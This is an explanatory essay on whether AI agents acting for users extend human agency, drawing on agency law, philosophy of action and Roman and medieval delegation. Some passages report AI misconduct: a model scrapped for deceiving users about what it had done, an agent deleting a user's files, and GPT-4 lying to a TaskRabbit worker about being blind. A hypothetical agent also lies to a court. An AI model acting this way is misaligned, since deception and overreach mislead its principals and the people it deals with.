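# Whether AI agents extend human agency by acting on people's behalf

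## What AI agents are and what delegating to them means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal set by a person or an organisation, taking a series of actions with the tools and permissions it has. It can book a flight, fill in a form or send a letter, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves its user to act. In the Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) illustrates the difference with a coworker's email: a chatbot helps draft the reply, but an agent could in theory receive the email, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer on its own.

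Several large AI companies launched personal agents in September and October 2026 and market them as extensions of their users. *Introducing dots*, OpenAI's launch page for its agents, which it calls dots, has the headings "Dots are an extension of you" and "You're always in control". These claims are separate, because an agent could get a lot done while its user decides very little, or fail at an errand even though its user approved every step. Whether AI agents extend human agency, meaning a person's capacity to form purposes and achieve them, depends on both claims.

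Suppose a landlord is withholding a former tenant's $1,200 deposit. The tenant works full-time and knows no housing law, so they tell an AI agent to recover the money. The agent reads the lease, writes to the landlord, negotiates over the landlord's partial offer and, when that fails, files a claim in court. If the claim succeeds, the tenant recovers money the landlord would otherwise have kept. But the tenant may never have read the lease, seen the letters or considered whether to sue someone whose reference the next landlord will want.

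### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a harness, which supplies tools (such as a web browser, a mailbox, or a folder of files) and carries out the model's requests to use them. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots that borrows the design of coding agents, describes the cycle that follows. The harness gathers the context the model will read, which consists of standing instructions, the record of earlier steps, and new information about the surroundings. The model processes this context and names an action. The harness executes the action and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats. When the model responds without requesting a tool, the task ends and its response serves as the report of the outcome.

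For the tenant, the opening context might hold the instruction, the date and a list of tools. The model requests the lease, and the harness opens the file and adds its text to the context. A clause in the lease requires the landlord to itemise any deductions within thirty days, so the model next requests a search of the tenant's mailbox for such a list. The search finds nothing. The model then writes a letter citing the clause and requests that the harness send it. When the landlord replies four days later, the harness adds the reply to the context and the cycle resumes. The model arrived at the letter from the results of the earlier steps, without a programmer having written a rule that connects a missing list to a letter about that clause.

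*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats this dependence on results as the defining property. Its definition covers any system that perceives, keeps a record of the current state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback in pursuit of an objective. This excludes a single call to a model and a script that runs the same way whatever happens.

The loop goes back to ReAct, a method that alternated a language model's reasoning with actions and observations of their results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, calls the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". On any turn the model may choose the wrong subgoal, fill in a tool request incorrectly, overlook that a result is incomplete or that an adversary planted it, lose track of established facts, or stop for the wrong reason. A wrong stop would be easy to miss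 in the deposit case. If the landlord replies "I will look into it" and the model then writes an optimistic summary instead of another tool request, the errand ends while the landlord still has the 1,200 dollars.

### What public agents can do in late 2026

The public can already delegate errands of roughly this kind. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates for its user. It launched in the United States in September and is free for most uses. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Meta advertises results such as a higher price for a used car and a lower bill. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) announces that dots are now available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one of its examples, which is close to the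 tenant's errand, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a similar agent, so far available only through a waitlist, that also checks with its user before acting.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and they show what the products offer rather than how often they succeed. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a test by someone outside the company, Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer. Newton's dot declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped him with a form from an insurance broker by tracking down his lease and gathering details from budget papers and city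 websites. After limited testing, Newton called the dot highly capable, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

Kwa and colleagues offer a more systematic measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It has risen rapidly on their software and research tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cautions that the test tasks are comparatively clean, that many uses require a success rate far above 50%, and that the hours a human would need indicate how complex a task is, not how long an agent can safely run unattended.

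### Three meanings of "agent"

In philosophy, an agent is a being that acts on its purposes. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes the old argument that acting intentionally sets human beings apart from simpler life-forms and machines. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton (2025) instead treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representation of one's surroundings, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning, and autonomy, which is the exercise of the other six without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room have little of most of these, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that each is an agent to some degree. Today's AI agents have considerably more of these capacities, but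 they mostly have no say in the end goal. Humans set that goal, and the software forms the subgoals and carries out the plan.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person (the principal) and another person (the agent) both assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement for a client fits this definition. Software does not, because it is not a person and cannot itself assent. Under this definition, someone who subscribes to a "personal agent" therefore does not acquire an agent with a legal duty of loyalty to them.

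Computer scientists have used "agent" loosely to describe systems. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that his field has for decades "viewed all systems as agents", some of them very simple. Recent usage is narrower but unsettled. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some authors call any component that responds to a prompt an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. The paper adopts the first definition, whether or not the component has tools. That definition is too broad for questions about delegation, because software that only returns text changes nothing on its user's behalf until the user acts on that text.

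Marketing blurs the different meanings of "agent" and "agency". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that, at the launch of dots, OpenAI's chief executive said users can delegate work as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". "High agency" is praise for a person's initiative, a chief of staff acts for an employer, and the product is software. It is clearer to use "AI agent" for software that acts and "human delegate" for a person who acts for someone else.

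### Principal, mandate and delegation

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone or something acts. In a 1976 paper, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described delegation as engaging another to perform a service in a way that hands over some authority to decide. The tenant hands over such authority, unlike a person using a calculator, because someone has to choose the tone of the letter, the figure to accept and when to sue. The arrangement is useful because the tenant can leave those choices open. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi could not serve the public if passengers had to specify every action on the way.

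The mandate is what the principal has authorised, including the goal, the permitted means and the limits. "Recover my deposit" gives a goal but leaves open whether the agent may accept 900 dollars, pay a court fee, threaten a bad review or describe a stained carpet as clean. US law fills such gaps for human delegates by tying their actual authority, in the American Law Institute's account, to what they reasonably believe the principal wishes, given what the principal has communicated. Providers, the companies that build or run AI agents, let users write down some of the limits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users give a dot goals, define what it can do on its own and set custom rules, with a separate check before it acts. Muse's users choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it.

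A permission, however, usually covers more than the mandate. Once the tenant lets the agent send email, it can send a careful letter to the landlord or an angry one to the tenant's employer. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, list what outsiders would need to know about an agent's action: which agent is acting and for whom, who authorised it, exactly what it is authorised to do, for how long and under what conditions, and whether anyone can revoke the permission. A landlord who receives an ordinary email from the tenant's account learns hardly any of this.

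### The principal-agent problem

Delegating decisions creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. The delegate usually knows more than the principal about the task and how well it was done, and may want different things. For example, a lawyer who bills by the hour may prolong a dispute, and the client will find this hard to notice because they lack the legal knowledge they hired the lawyer for.

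With an AI agent, the gap in knowledge can be just as wide. The software has processed the lease, the local rules and the whole correspondence, while the tenant sees a summary. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. The agent may also lack information that the tenant has. Komaitis and Chowdhury write that delegates in general work from incomplete information and so may inadvertently act against the principal's interest. An AI agent, for example, may have no record that the tenant's sister rents from the same landlord. Komaitis and Chowdhury also point out that a company typically builds and manages the agent. The interests that diverge from the tenant's may therefore be the provider's, whether or not the software can be said to want anything.

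Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of the problem into parts, which TheoryHub's *agency costs*, an entry in an online reference work on academic theories, gives as a sum:

agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends watching the delegate. Bonding is what the delegate spends guaranteeing good conduct, such as by posting a surety. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because their interests diverge. Suppose the tenant spends two hours checking the agent's drafts, with that time valued at 25 dollars an hour, and the agent settles for 1,050 dollars where a perfectly loyal and competent delegate would have recovered all 1,200. Monitoring has cost 50 dollars and the residual loss is 150. Ten hours of checking might have caught the weak settlement, but would have cost 250 dollars, which is more than the 200 dollars in monitoring and residual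 loss combined. A sensible principal stops checking when another hour costs more than it saves, and accepts the remaining loss. Before paying for the agent, the tenant is still 1,000 dollars better off than if nobody had pursued the claim.

An AI agent owns nothing it could pledge, so its provider bears the expense of bonding. Meta runs a separate program, the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta also gives users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. The trail makes monitoring easier, but somebody still has to read it. If an agent writes forty letters in an evening, the principal has to check all forty at their usual reading speed.

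### Reach, fidelity, control and answerability

The question of whether the agent "extended" the tenant covers four things that need to be tested separately. Reach is the range and quantity of things a principal can bring about. A tenant who can now manage a lawsuit, but could not before, has gained reach. Fidelity is how closely the agent's acts match what the principal meant, which the instruction may express badly. Control is the principal's ability to direct, check, stop and reverse what the agent does. Answerability means having to explain an act and bear its consequences.

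When people act for themselves, these four mostly go together. A tenant who writes the letter by hand says roughly what they mean, can stop mid-sentence, and has to answer for it afterwards. Philosophers disagree about when an act done by another counts as one's own, but on any view, someone who delegates can have some of the four without the others.

Greater reach often requires giving up some control. Chai and Railton note that a driverless car has to avoid accidents without time to consult a human, and that the autonomy that makes it useful also reduces human oversight. The deposit case is less urgent but involves the same choice. The tenant can stay in charge by having the agent ask before every letter, which takes up their evenings, or let it run alone for three weeks, in which case it may recover the money through decisions the tenant never made.

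Access can also bring reach without fidelity. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and the agent deleted files from her Mac. Control doesn't guarantee fidelity either. The tenant may approve a letter that accepts 700 dollars "in full and final settlement" without realising that the phrase gives up the other 500. Fidelity is also possible without control. While the tenant is asleep, the agent may send exactly the letter the tenant would have written.

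A principal can remain answerable for an agent's actions after losing control over them. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through others without letting them escape liability or the other consequences of their choices. If the same rule governs AI agents and the court claim describes the stained carpet as spotless, the tenant must answer for that statement despite never having seen it. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry instead that an act may pass through so many agents, platforms and tools that nobody in practice has to account for it, even though the records still show who authorised it.

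## When an act done by another counts as one's own

If a tenant's AI agent wins back a $1,200 deposit, the tenant has recovered the money, rather than merely received it, only if the agent's act counts as the tenant's own. Whether it does may depend on how the agent went about it, which three cases can test. In the first, the tenant decides to sue, works out the claim, and tells the agent to file the form with those details. In the second, the tenant says only "Recover my deposit", and the agent decides to reject the landlord's offer of $900 and go to court. In the third, the agent wins by telling the court that a stained carpet was spotless, a lie the tenant neither asked for nor knew about.

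Four accounts from philosophy and psychology are relevant to these cases. They concern the permission a person gives, the devices that become part of a person, the person's readiness to guide the act, and the person's ability to get others to act.

### Authorisation

In *Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1651) argues that ownership of an act depends on permission. He calls someone who speaks or acts for another, such as an attorney, deputy or lieutenant, an "actor", and the person who owns those words and actions the "author". He compares owning an action to owning goods. When an actor makes an agreement with the author's permission, it binds the author "no lesse than if he had made it himselfe".

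Hobbes writes that people who give a representative authority "without stint" own everything the representative does in their name, whereas people who set limits own only what they commissioned. A tenant who authorises only one polite letter therefore owns only that letter, but one who tells an agent to do whatever it takes owns the letters, the refusal of the 900 dollars and the lawsuit, including steps the tenant could not have foreseen.

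Ownership of this kind can arise too easily. A person can hand over unlimited authority with a click and know nothing of what follows, and it would be odd to call the result an exercise of that person's will. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that legitimate delegation cannot arise from passive use of a system or from broad acceptance of a platform's generic terms. Users must be able to decide which activities they delegate, and to suspend, change or withdraw the authority later. A follower of Hobbes could accept these as conditions for giving authority in the first place. But even under these conditions, a tenant who knowingly writes "do whatever it takes" still owns acts they would have forbidden if the agent had asked.

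An act can be a person's own in more than one sense. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes three senses of responsibility with the example of Herbert, a personnel executive whom an inquiry holds responsible for rejecting a candidate because of her ethnicity. The finding might mean that Herbert deserves blame (accountability), that he is the one who can explain the decision (answerability, which here does not include bearing the consequences), or that the decision was his and reflects his values (attributability). Hobbes explains well why an agreement binds the tenant, but he gives less reason to think that it reflects the tenant's values.

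Hobbes held that an actor who only pretends to have authority binds himself, "there being no Author but himselfe". An AI agent that exceeds its mandate cannot pay a debt or keep a promise, so the same rule would leave nobody bound, and liability law has to fill the gap. Hobbes discussed inanimate things only as things that people represent. An overseer can act for a bridge, for example, although the bridge cannot authorise anyone. He did not consider an inanimate thing acting for a person.

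### Extension

A device's work might also be a person's own because the device is part of the person. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the example of Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into slots. Players press a button to rotate a shape partly to find out whether it will fit. Turning it 90 degrees this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button, while rotating it in the head takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking had it happened inside.

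They go on to argue that beliefs can lie outside the head too. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook, and looks up there that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Inga recalls the same address from memory. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the address before he looked it up. Four features of the case support them:

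1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers regard it as arguable whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed at some point, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever endorsing them. They also allow that another person can play the same part as the notebook that Otto, the man in their example, uses as his memory, so someone's beliefs might be embodied in a secretary or an accountant.

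The philosopher Brie Gertler treats external processing and external beliefs as separate parts of the argument, and considers the part about beliefs more contentious. Processing matters more for delegation, since an agent that plans a lawsuit does much more than store an address. But if Otto's four features are the standard, the agent meets them poorly. The tenant cannot have endorsed the plan in the past, because the agent has only just made it. A single errand also lacks constancy, and Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say Otto had a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook only once. Otto can safely endorse his notes automatically because he wrote them. A tenant who accepts whatever the agent reports also meets the condition of automatic endorsement, but gives up the checks that might show the report to be false.

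Defenders of a rival view, embedded cognition, hold that the notebook is a cause of Otto's thinking but not part of it. Clark and Chalmers answer that mentioning the notebook in every explanation of what Otto does adds a needless step, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, doubt that studying the mechanisms alone can settle the question, because one can often describe the same aid either way. They add that a device might be part of a person's cognition without being part of the person as an agent.

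They focus on the AI-extender, a device that does substantial cognitive work as a non-autonomous part of its user. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a device E, and A+E for a collective of two agents, a notation they credit to Hernández-Orallo and Vold. A taxi driver who finds her way with a navigation app forms an A[E] rather than an A+E, because the app has no autonomy. A delivery robot has autonomy, so it is not an extender. An AI agent that corresponds with a landlord for three weeks is more like the robot than the app, which suggests that extension covers few of the errands people most want AI agents to do.

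Even a non-autonomous device can stop extending its user. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who cannot read other people's emotions until he wears a helmet that recognises them, and Reko, whose assistant app schedules his days and suggests his replies until he feels that he no longer makes his own decisions. They find it natural to count the helmet as part of Riku, but to treat the assistant as something outside Reko that suppresses his agency. Their reason is that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to that agent. This is plausible, but it means that whether a device counts as part of its user depends on what it does to him over time, which Reko could not have known when he installed the app.

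### Guidance

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked in "The Problem of Action" (1978) what separates the movements a person performs from those that merely happen. Under most theories of the time, according to Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), a movement was an action if the right beliefs and desires had caused it. Frankfurt looked instead at whether the person guides the movement while it occurs. Carter explains in a summary of Frankfurt that when a person's pupils dilate in fading light, the movement serves a purpose but is not an action, because the person does not guide it.

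A person can guide something without doing anything to it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and may never touch the controls, but still guides the car, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. If an AI agent handles a tenant's dispute and the tenant reads each draft without changing it, the tenant may be guiding the dispute in much the same way.

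Alfred Mele objects that the driver could hardly be satisfied with the car's motion without some desire or intention about it. If so, it is natural to think that the intention causes the coasting, which would make guidance a version of the old causal theory. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home. Coasting does not interfere with that, so the driver lets it continue without needing an intention to coast. Mele has shown that the driver could have such an intention, but not that the driver must. The reply is useful for delegation, because a tenant cannot form an intention about every sentence in a letter they did not write. On Di Nucci's reading, it may be enough that they intend to recover the deposit and are ready to step in.

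But standing ready to intervene is often difficult. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes how people who supervise automated systems often have too little information and too little time, and tend to accept passively what the system proposes. The driver can at least see the road and has a foot near the brake, but a tenant who is asleep when the agent accepts a settlement cannot intervene, however willing they would have been.

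*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops a related idea for machines, beginning with autonomous weapons. It draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for a decision only if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin as a way of deciding, and cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two requirements for meaningful human control from this theory. The system must track the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use.

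Tracking depends on what the system would have done if things had been different. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. An AI agent can be right by similar luck. Suppose the tenant would want a milder letter if a relative rented from the same landlord, but the agent would send a harsh letter regardless. The agent then fails to track that reason, even if no relative rents there and the tenant wants the harsh letter. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes this kind of control as depending more on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons than on their direct causal influence on it. On this view, operating a system directly doesn't guarantee control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note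 that a person "in the loop" may do no more than press a button when a light goes on.

The relevant reasons in the tracking requirement may belong to designers, legislators or others, not just the user. An agent that refuses to exaggerate a claim because its provider built it to be honest might therefore be under meaningful human control while ignoring its user's wishes. Meeting the requirement is not enough to make an act the user's.

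Kozlovski also notes that reasons do not always single out one best act. The tenant may care about the money, a quick end to the dispute and a decent reference. Suing for 1,200 dollars serves the first, and taking 900 now serves the other two. If the tenant's reasons favour neither course, an agent that tracks them perfectly must still choose on some other basis. Kozlovski treats this as a gap to fill in the theory, not as grounds for abandoning it. In this case the agent could sensibly ask the tenant. Questions take up the tenant's time, but this is one of the few points at which an answer would make the choice the tenant's own.

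### Proxy agency

The psychologist Albert Bandura was concerned more with how people get what they want than with who performs the act. His *Social cognitive theory* describes three forms of human agency. People exercise direct agency over what they can influence themselves, collective agency when they pool their efforts, and proxy agency when they rely on intermediaries who have resources, knowledge or means they lack. A client who hires a lawyer exercises agency by finding the lawyer, explaining the case and persuading the lawyer to take it on, but the brief is still the lawyer's work.

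The client gives up direct control in exchange, because the outcome now depends on the lawyer's skill and goodwill. The tenant makes the same exchange when using an AI agent.

Bandura's wider theory ties agency to intention and forethought, so people who get results through others exercise agency only if they have an outcome in mind and act to bring it about. This keeps the theory from implying that a child exercises agency over the household whenever its parents fetch what it cries for. A harder problem is that an account built around outcomes explains little about the means. Two tenants might each recover 1,200 dollars through an intermediary, one with an honest claim and the other with a forged receipt. Bandura's theory can explain why both exercised agency, but deciding whose act the forgery was requires looking at authorisation or guidance.

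### The tool-or-second-agent dilemma

These accounts make it possible to examine an argument that AI agents cannot extend anyone's agency very far:

1. An AI agent either only carries out what its user has decided or makes decisions of its own.
2. If it only carries out the user's decisions, it is a tool. Its acts are the user's, but it adds little judgment.
3. If it makes decisions of its own, it is a second agent, so its acts are not the user's.
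4. Acts that are not the user's do not extend the user's agency.
5. Therefore an AI agent extends its user's agency either very little or not at all.

The conclusion already goes too far for tools, because a tool that adds little judgment can still greatly extend what a person can do. A tenant who works whenever the court office is open gains a lot from software that files a form at midnight. Still, much of the promise of AI agents lies in the decisions they make, as Chai and Railton's driverless taxi illustrates. The third premise therefore matters most.

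The argument that the acts of a system which makes decisions cannot be its user's combines two claims, that such a system is a second agent and that a second agent's acts cannot also be the user's. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, disputes the first. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses the start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots build a makeshift component and produce a working car that differs from the design. Calderonio holds that the robots did not decide to adapt, because they were executing a program that allowed for adaptation from the beginning, and that a machine which cannot start without a person's input does not really act.

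Even if that is right, it does not follow that the person who pressed the button made the makeshift component. Calderonio himself thinks it may be too much to hold that person fully responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control. If the robots did not act either, making the component was nobody's act. So even if software is not an agent, what it does may not count as the user's own act.

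The claim that a second agent's acts cannot also be the user's is easier to answer. An attorney is fully an agent, yet an offer the attorney makes within the client's instructions is also the client's offer. Whether something similar holds for an AI agent depends on what the user contributes. Setting the goal is not enough, since a tenant who asks an agent to get a deposit back and then cannot be reached for three weeks is close to the position of the person at the start button. Being able to intervene is not enough either. A neighbour who knows the tenant's password could stop the agent at any moment, but the letters it sends are not the neighbour's, because they serve no purpose of the neighbour's.

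The case changes when the same person does both. Suppose the tenant wants the deposit back, receives each draft a day before it goes out, understands it and could stop it. The agent composed the letter, but the tenant's relation to its sending is much like that of Frankfurt's driver to the coasting car. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule. It remains plausible for work that is too fast, too long or too technical for the user to follow, which is often the work where delegating saves the most effort.

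According to that work, the fourth premise is the questionable one. A client whose lawyer wins a case has exercised proxy agency, even though the lawyer performed most of the acts. If human agency includes bringing things about in accordance with one's purposes, an AI agent can extend it through acts that its user did not perform. Like the client, the user gains the ability to get results, but not the skill of whoever acts for them or full authorship of those acts.

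### The accounts applied to the tenant

The four accounts differ most when the agent chooses the strategy or lies:

| Account | Files the form as told | Chooses the strategy | Wins by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The tenant's act | The tenant's act if the mandate covers going to court | The tenant's act only if the mandate was unlimited or allowed lying |
| Extension | The tenant's act, with the agent as a tool or, after constant use, a part of the tenant | A joint result of two agents | Not the tenant's act |
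| Guidance | The tenant's act | The tenant's act if the tenant could follow the plan and stop it | Not the tenant's act, unless the tenant saw the lie and let it stand |
| Proxy agency | Direct agency, using a tool | The tenant's agency, exercised through the agent's act | The tenant's agency only if the tenant wanted to win on those terms |

The filing case is easy because the tenant made every decision that mattered. If the AI agent chooses the strategy, an advocate of extension has to say that two agents were at work, since the plan came from a system with considerable autonomy. An advocate of authorisation would look at the wording of the tenant's instruction, and an advocate of guidance would look at what the tenant could see and do while the plan unfolded. The same lawsuit could therefore count as the tenant's act on Hobbes's view, because the instruction was broad, but not on Frankfurt's,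 because the tenant was on a long flight when the agent filed it.

Disagreement is sharpest over lying. In a well-known test that Calderonio discusses, OpenAI's GPT-4 model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The experimenters had prompted it to reason at that point but had not told it to lie. Authorisation has the uncomfortable implication that someone who grants authority without limit owns such a lie, however much it would have appalled them. Guidance seems closer to the truth, because an agent that would have described the carpet as spotless whether or not the tenant objected was not responding to the tenant's reasons.

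The tenant may still deserve blame for the lie and its consequences, even if the lie was not their act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases to a drunk driver, who cannot drive responsibly at the time of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. A tenant who switched off the agent's requests for approval, knowing that it sometimes invented facts, is responsible for a similar choice.

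The tenant's response to discovering the lie also matters. Hobbes held that people who have lost their reason cannot be authors of what they do in that state, unless they judge it reasonable once they recover. The tenant never lost their reason, but they were just as unable to judge a statement they had not seen. They reject the lie if they find it in the court file and correct it. If they read it, say nothing and keep the money, it is much harder for them to claim that the lie was only the agent's.

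## How people acted through others before AI agents

Hobbes's attorney and Bandura's lawyer are free adults who work for a fee and can resign. People have also acted through slaves, merchants in ports they never visited, companies and, in the 1990s, simple software. Each arrangement let principals do more than they could alone, but made them depend on a delegate they could not always watch. Several of the methods principals used to control delegates relied on things software lacks, such as a career it could lose.

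### Roman slaves who ran businesses

Under Roman law a slave could not own property or owe a debt. *Callistus' Case* (Zwalve, 2002) describes how slaves nevertheless ran banks, factories, shops and schools. Many of them managed a peculium, a fund that the owner set aside and recorded separately from the rest of the estate. It could include money, land, debts due from customers and other slaves. Legally the fund still belonged to the owner, who could shrink it or take it back.

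At first a slave's contracts could benefit the owner but could not create debts for the owner, which gave outsiders little reason to rely on a slave's promises. From about the second century BC the praetors, the magistrates in charge of civil justice, gave creditors several ways to sue. The rules survive in the Digest, a collection of jurists' opinions that the emperor Justinian issued in 533 and that Scott (1932), in *The Digest or Pandects*, translates into English. One remedy, the action on the peculium, limited the owner's liability to the fund, and the owner's own claims came out first:

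most that creditors can recover = value of the peculium − what the slave owes the owner

Suppose a slave runs a pottery with a fund worth 100 gold coins, and owes 30 to the owner and 90 to a clay supplier. The owner's 30 is deducted first, so the supplier can recover 70 and loses the other 20. The supplier can't claim the owner's house or farms. However, an owner who fraudulently emptied the fund remained liable, and creditors could also claim any gain from the deal that had reached the owner's estate. A creditor named Callistus, who wanted more than the fund held, learned of the second exception from the emperor's officials in 222.

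Roman slave owners profited at limited risk by backing their slaves in business. Zwalve reports that a well-secured long-term loan earned an average of 4 to 6 per cent in the first century, and argues that backing an enterprising slave could earn far more. Backing slaves also let senators profit from trades they considered beneath them.

When a Roman owner appointed someone, slave or free, to manage a shop or command a ship, the owner was fully liable for contracts made within the terms of the appointment. The jurist Ulpian reasoned, in Scott's translation, that people who benefit from a manager's acts should also answer for the manager's contracts. But if a shipowner appointed a master only to carry vegetables or hemp and the master agreed to carry marble, the contract did not bind the owner.

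Outsiders who dealt with a Roman shop manager or ship's master had difficulty seeing the terms of his appointment, just as outsiders who deal with an AI agent have difficulty seeing the mandate from its user. A shop owner who wanted nobody to deal with a manager had to post a notice in plain letters, in a conspicuous place and in a language that local people read. If rain destroyed the notice, or the manager took it down to deceive a customer, the owner was liable again. The rules for ships favoured outsiders more, because a merchant in a strange port had no time to investigate the master. Even an owner who had told the master "You shall not employ Titius" was liable for contracts that Titius made as the master's substitute.

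Someone who lent a ship's master money for repairs had to know that the ship needed them, and could not recover the whole loan from the owner if it was much larger than the repairs required. But the lender did not have to check that the master spent the money on the ship. The owner, who had chosen the master, bore the risk that the money would be misspent.

Owners could use force on slaves who disobeyed, but force works poorly when nobody can see what a manager is doing. *Slavery and Information* (2013) argues that owners therefore offered rewards, and finds that slaves whose work was hard to monitor had better chances of being freed, both in Rome and in the Atlantic world. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, adds that the money for buying freedom often came from the peculium, the fund an owner let a slave manage, and that slaves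 could apparently meet the price within years rather than decades. Slaves who increased the fund were working towards their own freedom, which owners could offer as a reward only because they were withholding it.

Delegates still disobeyed. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020) discusses a slave who was allowed to spend eight gold coins on another slave but paid more, and one who borrowed money supposedly for his owner's benefit but spent it on something else. In a case that Zwalve recounts, an owner put a slave in charge of lending money on security. The slave branched out into other financial business, ran up debts and fled with the cash. The imperial lawyers thought the owner should not have to pay debts from business he had never authorised, but the emperor Severus held him liable for all the debts. Zwalve thinks this was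 because the owner had let the practice go on for a long time.

Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci argue that such problems kept these businesses small. Roman accounts were simple and no one independent certified them, so owners had to do much of the checking themselves. If *n* people own a business together and each spends *m* watching each of the others, the total cost is *n*(*n* − 1)*m*. Two owners together spend 2*m*, and ten spend 90*m*.

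Historians disagree about how much the peculium resembled a modern company. *Early elements of the corporate form* argues that the slave-run business had all the distinctive features of a corporation, including limited liability. *Incomplete Organizations* denies that it was a separate legal entity, because its creditors did not have first claim on its assets. The deduction rule supports this objection, since it put the owner's claims before those of the clay supplier. Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on the Peculium* (2013) reports that the legal historian Andreas Fleckner finds no surviving source showing that anyone used a peculium to organise a larger venture. The liability rules are therefore much better attested than the scale on which Romans used them.

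### The Maghribi traders

By sending goods to a delegate in another port, a merchant could trade in several places without travelling. But the delegate could sell a cargo for 100 dinars, report 80 and keep the difference, and if he was a free man, the merchant could not punish him as a Roman owner could punish a slave. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, examines how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who operated across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, dealt with this problem. Much of what historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old documents in a synagogue.

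Greif argues that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another, passed on news of misconduct in their letters and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. This deters a delegate from stealing if he would lose more in future income than he would gain. Suppose a delegate could steal 60 dinars from a merchant who pays him 10 dinars a year more than he could earn elsewhere, and he expects to work for four more years. If only that merchant dismisses him, he loses 40 dinars, which is less than he stole. If three merchants employ him on those terms and all of them dismiss him, he loses 120 dinars, which is more than he stole.

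A boycott of a cheating agent seems most vulnerable to the merchants he did not cheat, who might be tempted to keep employing him if he is capable. In Greif's model, they have a selfish reason to refuse. Because a known cheat can expect little future work, a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. The boycott therefore doesn't depend on solidarity, provided that news of cheating travels and traders expect one another to join in.

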